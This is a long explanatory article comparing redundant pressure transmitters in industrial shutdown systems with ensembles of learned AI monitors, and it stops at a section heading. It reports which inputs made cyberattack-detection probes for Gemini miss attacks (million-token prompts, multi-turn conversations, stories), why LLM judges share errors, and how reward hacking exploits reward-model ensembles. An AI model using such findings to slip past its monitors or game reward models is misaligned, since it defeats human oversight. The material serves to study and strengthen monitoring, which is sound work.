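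Hauge and colleagues say that plants may be able to use records of planned and unplanned shutdowns in place of some manual tests, but they urge great care. The records must provide the same information as the test they replace, and staff must identify any functions that the shutdown did not activate. A log that shows that each channel tripped but not when would not reveal a 4-second lag. A real emergency can also expose the fault, but too late for staff to fix it before the channel is needed.

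### Where the coverage and common-cause figures come from

Engineers usually estimate coverage by listing the ways a device can fail. Rausand and Lundteigen multiply each failure mode's share of dangerous undetected failures by the chance that the test reveals it, then add the results. The shares can come from OREDA, a collection of failure data from the oil and gas industry, and the chances can come from expert judgement or a checklist.

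In the worked case, calibration shifts might cause 45% of the failures, dead electronics 25% and slow response 30%. A static test that detects every calibration shift and all dead electronics, but no slow response, covers 70% of the failures. If the technician notices one slow transmitter in five, coverage rises to 76%.

A plant cannot measure a test's coverage from the test's own results, because they do not include the faults it missed. The plant needs a better test for comparison, and even then it would take a long time to collect enough failures. At the rates in the worked case, one channel develops a transient-only fault about once in 380 years. A plant with 25 such transmitters would expect one about every 15 years, so it could learn little about the true rate from a decade without any.

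Common-cause failures are rarer still. IEC 61508 includes a scoring method in which designers answer questions about factors such as channel separation and diversity, then convert the score into β, so the result depends heavily on judgement. *In Compliance Magazine* warns that analysts tend to treat correlated events as independent once a diagram shows them separately.

Identical sensors make this especially difficult. In *Request for references on measures to manage failures for homogeneous sensor redundancy*, Bennett (2019) replied to a Bosch engineer who wanted to use three to eight sensors of the same type in a safety system. The engineer wrote that convincingly demonstrating freedom from dependent failures in such an array "seems problematic". Bennett advised sending the data through several separate paths and studying how each sensor fails, but did not offer a way to calculate the dependence.

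The table shows how the PFD of the 2oo3 system varies with both figures. The other assumptions are the same as in the worked case. Values are in units of 10⁻⁴, so anything below 10 is in the SIL 3 range.

| Proof-test coverage | β = 2% | β = 5% | β = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 14 |
| 70% | 24 | 30 | 40 |
| 50% | 54 | 62 | 75 |

When the tests are perfect, raising β from 2% to 10% triples the PFD. At 70% test coverage, the same change raises the PFD by only about 60%. Lowering the coverage from 90% to 70% roughly triples it. If a plant's operators suspect that their tests miss many faults, identifying those faults will usually be more useful than refining β.

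The failure rate may be wrong by more than either figure. Hauge and colleagues report that manufacturers' predicted rates are often at least ten times lower than the rates seen in operation, partly because the predictions leave out systematic failures. If a manufacturer claimed 10⁻⁷ per hour for the single channel in the worked case, the calculated PFD would be 0.0023 and the channel would appear to be in the SIL 2 range, although its true rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour puts it in the SIL 1 range.

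## Whether ensembles of learned monitors hide faults in the same way

A learned monitor is a trained model that watches another system's inputs, outputs or internal state and flags trouble. Companies that run large language models use them to catch, for example, users who want help with a cyberattack. Training adjusts the model until it gives the right answers on labelled examples, so no engineer writes the rule it applies. Developers then test it on further examples from the same source. Some developers combine several monitors for the same reason that plants install several transmitters.

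A monitor can pass this test with a rule that fails on other data. Suppose nearly all the attacks in the training and test data contain a few hacking terms, and the monitor has learned to look for those terms. It scores well on the test but misses the same attack described in ordinary words. The fault was present from the start but didn't show on the test data, just as a slow transmitter's fault doesn't show while the pressure is constant.

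| Redundant transmitters | Learned monitors |
| --- | --- |
| The pressure in the pipe | The property to detect, such as whether a request is an attack |
| One channel | One trained monitor |
| Steady state | Data like the training data |
| A transient | Distribution shift: data unlike the training data |
| Slow response | A learned rule that works only on familiar data |
| A gap between readings | Disagreement between monitors |

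When the data shift, some monitors may fail while others don't, or they may fail on different inputs. Their disagreement then gives a warning, like the gap between a slow transmitter and a healthy one on a ramp. But the monitors may also keep agreeing while they are all wrong, as the two frozen vanes did near Pamplona, and comparing them then doesn't reveal the fault.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

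Divergence between models has a well-studied cause, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Developers normally choose a model for its low average error on held-out examples from the training distribution. Many different models usually have about the same low error, so the choice among them depends on accidents such as the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting weights. These models may behave differently on unfamiliar data, and their error on the held-out examples doesn't show how each will behave there.

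To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their seeds. They then tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on versions with heavy artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test pictures | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
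| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's ImageNet score was also a poor predictor of its score on damaged pictures.

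Disagreement between copies also rose under shift. On average, two copies gave different labels to 24.5% of ImageNet pictures showing the kinds of object in ObjectNet, and to 50.9% of the pictures in ObjectNet itself. A comparator that tracked the rate of disagreement would have detected the change.

Comparing two copies would still have missed many errors. An average pair agreed on 49.1% of the ObjectNet pictures. Both copies were right on at most 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong label to at least 23%. When two copies agreed, they were therefore wrong at least 47% of the time.

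The researchers repeated the test with 30 copies of a larger model, all fine-tuned from one model trained on a much bigger set of pictures. These copies were right on 52.0% of ObjectNet and disagreed on only 25.3%, so by the same arithmetic they shared a wrong label on at least 22.7%. They were right twice as often as the copies of the smaller model and disagreed half as often, but the minimum rate of shared error hardly changed.

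A medical example is closer to the slow transmitter. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the seed. Two of the copies were nearly identical in how well their predicted risks matched the actual frequency of disease on the four camera types in the training data, but they differed clearly on a fifth, new type. Accuracy across all ten copies also varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, though only 287 pictures came from that camera.

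Changing the seed does not help when models score better on the training data by learning the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks did predict cancer in those photographs, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. Every copy trained on the same photographs could learn to use the ink, and all would lack that clue for a patient no doctor had yet examined. A misleading pattern in shared data therefore tends to make monitors wrong together, unlike underspecification, which tends to make them diverge.

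### When test scores do predict performance

Performance under some shifts is predictable despite underspecification. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. After a standard rescaling of both accuracies, most of the models lay close to a straight line. R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) was between 0.88 and 0.997 for most of the shifts in their main comparison. Accuracy usually fell under shift, but by an amount that could be predicted from accuracy on familiar data.

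The exceptions were large. In detecting tumour in tissue samples, models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model, so the random seed was not the only cause. Training on artificially varied pictures reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it.

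These results conflict with those of D'Amour and colleagues less than they seem to. A line fitted to models of very different quality can explain nearly all the variation and still leave a few points of scatter among models with the same test score. Those are the models a designer would combine in an ensemble. Monitors with equal accuracy can also give different answers. Two monitors that are each wrong on 30% of inputs disagree on 60% if their errors never overlap, and on none if they always make the same errors. The ResNet copies had almost the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but an average pair disagreed on half the pictures.

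Later work has narrowed the rule further. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models that score better on familiar data do worse on shifted data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined a task closer to monitoring, detecting inputs unlike the training data. Across 56 image models, detection improved with ordinary accuracy up to a baseline of about 76% (rank correlation 0.38). Above the baseline the correlation was −0.082, too weak for accuracy to be much use in predicting detection.

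### Activation probes on long and multi-turn inputs

A language model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Running it takes little extra computation because the language model has already calculated them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to detect cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed.

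Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The tests also included prompts of up to about a million tokens, with a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. The table gives the share of attacks that three of the probes missed.

| Attacks | Similar attacks in training | Linear-mean probe | Attention probe | Rolling-attention probe |
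| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short prompts | yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Conversations of several turns | yes | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% |
| Long prompts | no | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% |
| Short prompts rewritten as stories | no | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% |

The three probes seem comparable on short prompts, but the linear-mean probe fails on long ones because it scores each token and averages the scores over the whole prompt. Suppose attack tokens score +5, ordinary tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. A 500-token prompt with 200 attack tokens averages +1.4, which raises an alarm. A 900,000-token prompt with the same 200 attack tokens averages almost exactly −1, which does not.

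The attention probe weights tokens by learned relevance, but it still spreads that weight over the whole prompt, so a huge number of slightly relevant tokens can dilute the attack's effect on the score. The rolling-attention probe averages only within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so a window inside the attack scores about the same in a long prompt as in a short one.

The published miss rates are enough to show that some pairs of probes disagree on long attacks while others make the same errors. The linear-mean and rolling-attention probes can have disagreed on at most 22.3% of short attacks, the sum of their miss rates. They must have disagreed on at least 96% of long attacks, so a comparator between them would have given a clear warning. But the linear-mean and attention probes both missed at least 87% of long attacks, so comparing them would have shown agreement on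 the wrong answer.

A 2oo3 vote among the three probes would miss at most 16% of the short attacks and at least 87% of the long ones. A comparator that used the majority as its standard would flag the rolling-attention probe as faulty, just as the A321's computers rejected the one working vane. A 1oo3 vote would miss at most 3% of the long attacks. It would add few false alarms here, because the combined rate could not exceed the sum of the three probes' rates, which is about 2% on ordinary short prompts and 1.7% on ordinary long ones. The rate could be much higher with other probes. One in the study, which took the single highest-scoring token for each of 20 learned patterns, raised an alarm on 82% of harmless long prompts.

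Each of the three probes missed about 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, but these rates don't show how much their misses overlap. To find out whether voting would help, a designer has to record each probe's answer on every prompt.

The alarm settings also affect these results. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on short prompts and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The attention probe raised no alarms on harmless long prompts, which suggests that its scores are lower on all long prompts. A lower threshold for long prompts might catch some of the missed attacks.

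Adding long prompts to the training data worked more reliably. An attention probe trained on them missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but it cost 22 times as much to train. Training on a type of attack did not always prevent misses, however. The rolling-attention probe missed three times as many multi-turn attacks as short ones, even though the probes had been trained on multi-turn attacks. Some of that gap may arise because multi-turn attacks are harder to detect, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor with written instructions, also missed more of them (13.5%, compared with 8.6% of short ones).

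Choosing a better seed reduced error less than changing the probe design. The researchers trained each type of probe from 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. Its weighted test error was lower than a typical seed's by a median of 0.003, while replacing the linear-mean design with the best design lowered the error by 0.039. Another seed often did much better on the test data than the one they kept, so they could not reliably find the best seed from validation error, as underspecification would predict.

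### How many independent monitors an ensemble is worth

Shared errors reduce the value of extra monitors, and a standard formula from survey statistics measures the loss. Let the errors of k monitors each have variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two monitors. The variance of their average error is

σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

Independent monitors would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of monitors:

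k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This equals k when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many monitors the designer adds.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to LLM judges, which are language models that evaluate text. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of independent judges is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. At that correlation, a panel of any size would count as no more than about 2.6 independent judges. The first five judges provided an effective number of 1.96, and the other four added 0.22.

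All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, but it would have been right more than 99.9% of the time if they had voted independently. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. If the judges had voted independently with the same individual error rates, the majority would have been right on about 94%.

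Part of the correlation may reflect the choice of items. Kohli chose a third of them from those on which people disagreed most, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the difficulty of the items explained only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli trained them on the correct answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a smaller correlation among ten judges that chose the better of two responses. The judges were five freely downloadable models, each used with two styles of instruction. Their mean error correlation was 0.206, so they count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or 3.5, independent judges. Three of the most capable commercial models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although three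 different companies built them, they count as only 1.41 independent judges, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

The effective number measures how much independent evidence a panel holds. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often the majority is right, and their results on 400 pairs of responses clearly show the difference.

| Panel | Judges | Effective number | Majority vote right |
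| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten downloadable judges | 10 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three commercial judges | 3 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six commercial and five downloadable judges | 11 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective judges gave the best majority vote because its members were much more accurate. But a unanimous verdict from the three commercial judges is hardly more trustworthy than a verdict from one of them.

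Both studies measured correlation on fixed benchmarks, not how it changes under distribution shift. The correlation does depend on the data, since Hossain and colleagues' ten judges count as 3.5 independent judges on their main benchmark, 3.4 on another set of responses, and 2.9 on a set about safety. A correlation measured on familiar data may therefore be too low for the conditions in which monitors matter most, just as a β estimated from ordinary failures may be too low for faults that appear only in transients.

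In an invented example, nine monitors each miss 5% of ordinary attacks, independently, and all nine miss every attack of a new kind. If one in every 1,000 attacks in the benchmark is of the new kind, the error correlation is about 0.019 and the nine count as about 7.8 independent monitors. If half of the attacks in use are of the new kind, the correlation is about 0.90 and they count as about 1.1. The monitors are the same in both cases, but the benchmark contained too few of the new attacks for the shared fault to have much effect on the average.

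The average correlation measured across a panel of judges can also fall while the panel's majority decisions become less reliable. Hossain and colleagues found that this can happen when errors are concentrated in one vulnerable group of judges.

Judges that work differently may still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared LLM judges with two decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. They looked at the errors each decision model made most confidently. For one model, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts on those items repeated the wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Errors in the human labels could account for some of this overlap, since a correct verdict counts as wrong when the label is wrong.

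This result limits a common way of saving money, in which a cheap monitor handles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to an expensive monitor. The expensive monitor never receives the inputs on which the cheap one is confidently wrong, and it can correct the cheap one's other errors only if it doesn't make the same ones. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, such combinations cut costs but were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Different designs are therefore weaker evidence of independence for learned monitors than different makes are for sensors, and a designer has to measure directly how much the monitors' errors overlap.

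### Errors that optimisation finds

Some shifts come from the system that the monitors evaluate. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. As training continues, the answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. They also move towards answers that the reward model overrates, because these raise the score as much as good answers do. Researchers call this reward hacking.

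Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used several reward models and scored answers conservatively. This practically eliminated overoptimization when they chose the best of several sampled answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a more guarded conclusion using preferences from human annotators instead of the synthetic labels used in the earlier experiments.

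Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their seeds, then trained five reward models from each, using further seeds. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. In the summarisation task, for example, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

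Ensembles benefited from this divergence, and the gain was larger when their members were pretrained separately. On the same summarisation task, the researchers measured how often a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the original model. Selection by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Averaging five that shared their pretraining won 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining won 90%.

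The members still rewarded some of the same bad habits, so the ensemble did too. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to about 50%, although people had not preferred lists. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality. When rewarded for factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles give useful warnings near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that training can push answers far beyond it, into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

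Many later designs reduce the computing that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several, including one that adds multiple small output layers to a single shared model and one that averages the weights of several reward models. But sharing the main model removes the differences in pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement can't reveal a shared mistake. Leaving aside fixed offsets, suppose evaluator j gives an answer the score

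q + c + uⱼ

where q is the true quality, c is an error that all the evaluators share and uⱼ is that evaluator's own error. If these errors are independent of one another and there are J evaluators, the variance of the average error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance among the scores, is Var(u)(J − 1)/J. The shared error c appears only in the average error, so disagreement can be low when the risk is high. It can also be high when the risk is low, because averaging removes most of the individual errors.

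No analysis of the scores alone can recover the shared error c, because every evaluator would give the same score if an answer's true quality were one point higher and the shared error one point lower. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence of quality. Pressure channels have the same problem when they all share an error, so engineers compare them with a fast reference.

Search makes a shared error more costly. If a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, Afrin and Shihab show that, on average, the score overstates the quality of the chosen answer by no more than any fixed offset plus

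√(2v log K)

where v describes the spread of the average error. The proof assumes that very large errors are at least as rare as in a bell curve with variance v. When the errors really do follow such a curve, v equals σ² divided by the effective number of evaluators.

In one of their tests with real models, four evaluators had an effective number of about 1.5. Using these four instead of one would lower the upper bound on overstatement by 18%, while four independent evaluators would halve it. Doubling the search from 4 answers to 8 raises the bound by 22%, which exactly cancels the benefit of the four evaluators. Actual overstatement may grow differently from the bound.

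Afrin and Shihab's limited experiments agree with the theory. On school mathematics problems, panels of five evaluators selected slightly better answers than single evaluators and overstated the answers' quality less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores reliably selected better answers than a plain average. But the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, and Afrin and Shihab say that results from this one task and one small model do not generalise. They also tried to certify a limit on the error for real data, but the limit was too wide to be useful.

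### Where the analogy fails

An engineer can calculate in advance which pressure ramps will push the gap between a slow transmitter channel and a healthy one past the threshold. No comparable calculation predicts how much learned monitors will disagree under a distribution shift of a given size. A more harmful shift does not necessarily make them diverge more. In the ResNet experiment, accuracy was 9.1% on pictures with altered contrast and 19.7% on pixelated ones, but it varied three times as much between copies on the pixelated pictures.

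Pressure has a known range and a known set of plausible transients, so engineers can list the conditions that a test should cover. Nobody has an agreed list of how requests to a language model can change. Kramár and colleagues tested long prompts, extended conversations and several kinds of disguise because they expected to meet them. A monitor that passes all of these tests may still fail on a change that nobody thought to include. Test coverage requires a list of the possible faults, so it is hard to define for learned monitors. Researchers can deliberately provoke disagreement, but they first need some idea of where to look.

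The reliability formulas also transfer poorly to learned monitors. They assume that faults arise at random during service, so a new transmitter is usually sound and two of the same make seldom fail on the same day. A learned monitor has its faults from the end of training, and every copy has the same ones. A second copy normally gives the same answer on the same input, so it adds little protection against these faults, whereas a second identical transmitter does protect against wear.

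Learned monitors have one advantage, which is that their disagreements can last long enough for an operator to investigate. A slow transmitter agrees with the others again soon after the pressure settles, but a shift in the data can last for months, and any disagreement it causes between monitors lasts too.

The operator may be unable to settle the disagreement, because often nothing can serve as the fast reference sensor does in a ramp test. Mathematics problems are an exception, because a program can check the final answer. For open-ended work, Afrin and Shihab used two separate models as stand-ins for true quality. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where one tended to prefer what the other marked down. Kohli could count errors only because 100 people had already labelled every item. Someone running monitors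 on live traffic would have to pay experts to label a sample that includes cases on which all the monitors agree, because a shared error could appear only in those cases.

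## Testing learned ensembles for faults that a shift would reveal

Nobody can calculate how far a set of learned monitors will diverge on unfamiliar data, so whoever approves an ensemble must measure the divergence first. The tester lists the shifts likely to occur in use, collects labelled examples of each, and tests every monitor and the ensemble's vote on them. After approval, the operator still has to watch for shifts that nobody listed.

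Ideas for the list can come from past incidents, planned changes such as longer prompts or a new language, and attacks on similar systems. The test for each shift needs harmless examples as well as attacks. One of Kramár and colleagues' probes flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, and such a probe could look excellent in a test that contained only long attacks.

### Counting joint errors

Each monitor's average accuracy doesn't show whether voting will help. In an invented example, three monitors each miss 300 of 1,000 attacks under either of two shifts.

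| Monitors that miss the attack | Attacks under shift A | Attacks under shift B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 | 670 |
| One | 700 | 40 |
| Two | 100 | 10 |
| All three | 0 | 280 |

Under shift A, a 2oo3 vote misses 100 attacks and a 1oo3 vote misses none. Under shift B, the two votes miss 290 and 280 respectively, hardly fewer than a single monitor.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, summarise joint errors with two measures. They apply them to sets of detectors that find objects in pictures from a simulated car's cameras. Coverage is the share of cases that at least one member gets right, and certainty is the share that all members get right. If Eᵢ is the set of cases that member i gets wrong and S is the set of all cases, then

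coverage = 1 − |E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ …| / |S|

certainty = 1 − |E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ …| / |S|

Earlier researchers used these measures for classifiers, which give one answer per picture. Nagao and Machida count individual objects instead. In one of their examples, a picture contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Neither detector gets the whole picture right, so coverage and certainty by picture are both zero. Coverage by object is 2/3, and certainty by object is 1/3.

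A voting rule that chooses among the members' answers has an accuracy between the ensemble's certainty and its coverage, which are 20% and 100% under shift A, and 67% and 72% under shift B. Nagao and Machida consider high coverage with low certainty ideal because it leaves the most room for voting to improve accuracy. But low certainty is not an advantage in itself. If two ensembles both have 99% coverage, the one with 95% certainty is at least 95% accurate under any such rule, while the accuracy of one with 60% certainty depends heavily on the rule.

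For monitors that answer yes or no, the tester should calculate coverage and certainty separately for attacks and for harmless inputs. A 1oo3 vote achieves the full coverage on attacks but only the certainty on harmless inputs, because it is right about a harmless input only when all three monitors raise no alarm. Requiring all three to agree before raising an alarm has the opposite effect.

A small test can easily miss a joint error. If all the monitors miss the same 1% of a certain type of attack, a test with 100 such attacks has a 37% chance of containing none of the missed ones. It takes about 300 attacks to lower that chance to 5%. These must be separate attacks, because 300 rewordings of the same ten would provide much less evidence.

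### Combining two monitors by AND or OR

With two monitors, an AND rule raises an alarm only when both monitors do, like 2oo2 voting in a shutdown system. An OR rule raises an alarm when either monitor does, like 1oo2 voting.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested both rules under shift in a small experiment with GPT-2 small, an early language model. The monitors had to recognise when the model was about to name a particular person as the receiver of an object. One monitor measured a feature of the model's activations, and the other used a hand-written rule to parse the sentence.

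The feature monitor's false-alarm rate was 1% on familiar sentences, 3% on sentences with new places and objects, and 4% on reworded sentences. The AND rule had no false alarms and caught every true case. The OR rule did no better than the feature monitor alone.

The test can't support Munigety's conclusion that the two monitors' false alarms were uncorrelated, because the hand-written rule never raised one. For the same reason, the AND rule couldn't raise one either. Munigety had also tuned the hand-written rule to the kinds of sentence in the test.

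A separate cost estimate assumes, more realistically, that the hand-written rule fails on 5% of queries. The AND rule then catches at most 94% of errors, compared with 99% for the feature monitor at its best setting. Munigety assumes that 2% of queries contain an error, that a missed error costs $50 and that a false alarm costs $0.42. Missing 6% of errors would then cost about $60 per 1,000 queries, while even a 4% false-alarm rate would cost about $16. At these prices, the AND rule reduces false alarms but increases missed errors, which are more expensive.

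### Whether different versions fail separately

If joint errors are too common, a designer can try ensemble members built in different ways. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported the classic test of this idea, which used ordinary software. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without communicating. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

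In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write programs. Each program decides from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers tried 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed 200 random tests. They then ran these 48 on a million new inputs.

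Of the 48 programs, 27 made no errors. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The 21 programs that made errors form 210 pairs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of these 121 pairs were of programs from different coding tools.

Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical error. Two conditions in the specification depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault will wrongly calculate that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 7. The two circles differ only when the triangle has an obtuse angle, so the fault doesn't show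 on other triangles.

The 200 acceptance tests were unlikely to reveal the fault, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A tester who had listed obtuse triangles as a case to check could have found it much sooner.

Ron and colleagues also calculated how majority voting would perform in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs.

| Failures per million inputs | Single programs | Groups of three |
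| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 387 | 131 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| Maximum | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |

Voting cut the mean number of failures by two-thirds, but one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program mean. The other 47 averaged 173 failures. The 95th percentile hardly changed because voting protects well against one bad program but not against two that share a mistake. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs.

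These results support using different versions, but they don't justify multiplying the failure rates as if the versions failed independently. The study covers one specification and one program per combination, so its exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

Multi-version perception can vary the input as well as the model. Nagao and Machida combine different detection models and images from different cameras on the same vehicle. A second camera helps when something blocks the view of the first, but it may not help if the detectors have all learned to miss the same kind of object.

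They also suggest using results from pairs of detectors to choose a group of three. This makes sense for a 2oo3 vote, which fails only when at least two members fail together. Its error rate therefore can't exceed the sum of the three pairs' joint error rates.

### Training models to disagree

Tests based on a list of shifts don't cover the ones nobody thought of. A tester who has unlabelled data from actual use can also look for models that fit the training data equally well but give different answers on the new data.

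*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces a method of this kind called DivDis. In one of its motivating examples, a set of chest X-rays, many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in place to treat it, so a model could learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Training an ordinary ensemble may not help, because each member tends to learn the same easy rule.

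DivDis trains one network with several prediction outputs, called heads. Every head has to fit the labelled training data. Training also penalizes mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled new data, which pushes those predictions towards statistical independence. Mutual information measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's.

The method aims for independence rather than complete disagreement, because a head that reversed all of another head's answers on the new data would still rely on the same feature. Suppose two heads each label half of the new pictures "cow" and the other half "camel". Their mutual information is 1 bit if they always agree or always disagree, and zero if they agree on a random half of the pictures. An optional second penalty keeps a head from giving every new picture the same label.

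If all the cows in the training data stand on grass and all the camels on sand, one head may learn to recognise the animal and another the background. One labelled picture of a cow in a desert then shows which head learned the animal. DivDis finds the pictures on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few of them, and DivDis keeps the head that classifies the most of these correctly. In tests where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, DivDis with four new labels did better than two other methods with 128.

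Someone approving an ensemble could use the same disagreements to decide which inputs experts should label. But Lee and colleagues note that the heads won't differ if only one rule fits the training data well. In the skin-cancer example, every head would probably use the ink marks if ignoring them made it much less accurate on the training data.

Detectron, a later method by Ginsberg and colleagues, uses disagreement between models to detect harmful shifts. It fine-tunes additional models to agree with the original model on training data and disagree with it on new data. If they disagree with it much more on a new batch than on familiar data, Detectron raises an alarm. The operator therefore has to keep the training data and fine-tune models while the system is in use.

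### Sampling disagreement with D3M

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, which avoids both requirements by replacing the fine-tuning with random sampling. The method has three stages.

1. **Training.** The last layer of the network produces a probability distribution over the scores for each class, instead of one fixed score per class. The deployed model, called the base model, averages the resulting class probabilities and chooses the most likely class.
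2. **Calibration.** The program takes a batch of familiar inputs that it didn't use in training. For each input it draws a set of scores at random, converts them to probabilities and draws a label from those. It calculates the share of labels in the batch that differ from the base model's answers, repeats the draw many times and records the highest share. It then does the same for many other batches.
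3. **Use.** The program calculates the highest share of disagreement for a batch of new inputs in the same way. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold set from the calibration results.

The threshold determines the false-alarm rate. If the operator accepts false alarms on 10% of familiar batches, the threshold is the value that 90% of the calibration results fall below. An operator who checked one batch an hour at that setting would get about 2.4 false alarms a day. Accepting only 1% would reduce this to about one every four days, but the program would miss more real shifts.

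Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M at the 10% setting on heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newly collected set of everyday pictures (CIFAR-10.1), and tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17). In all three, the base model was less accurate on the new data. The table gives the share of shifted batches that each method detected.

| Data | Batch size | D3M | Detectron | Deep ensemble |
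| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 69% | 82% | 64% |
| Everyday pictures | 10 | 40% | 37% | 33% |
| Everyday pictures | 50 | 74% | 83% | 68% |
| Tissue images | 10 | 89% | 97% | 14% |
| Tissue images | 50 | 99% | 96% | 82% |

D3M was usually close to Detectron and needed less computing in use, but it was less consistent. On heart-disease batches of 50, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. Nguyen and colleagues say it therefore needs more careful tuning.

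They also tested a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days. Its accuracy hardly fell on patients from later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on other age groups, its accuracy fell noticeably, and D3M detected the shift.

### What D3M's guarantee assumes

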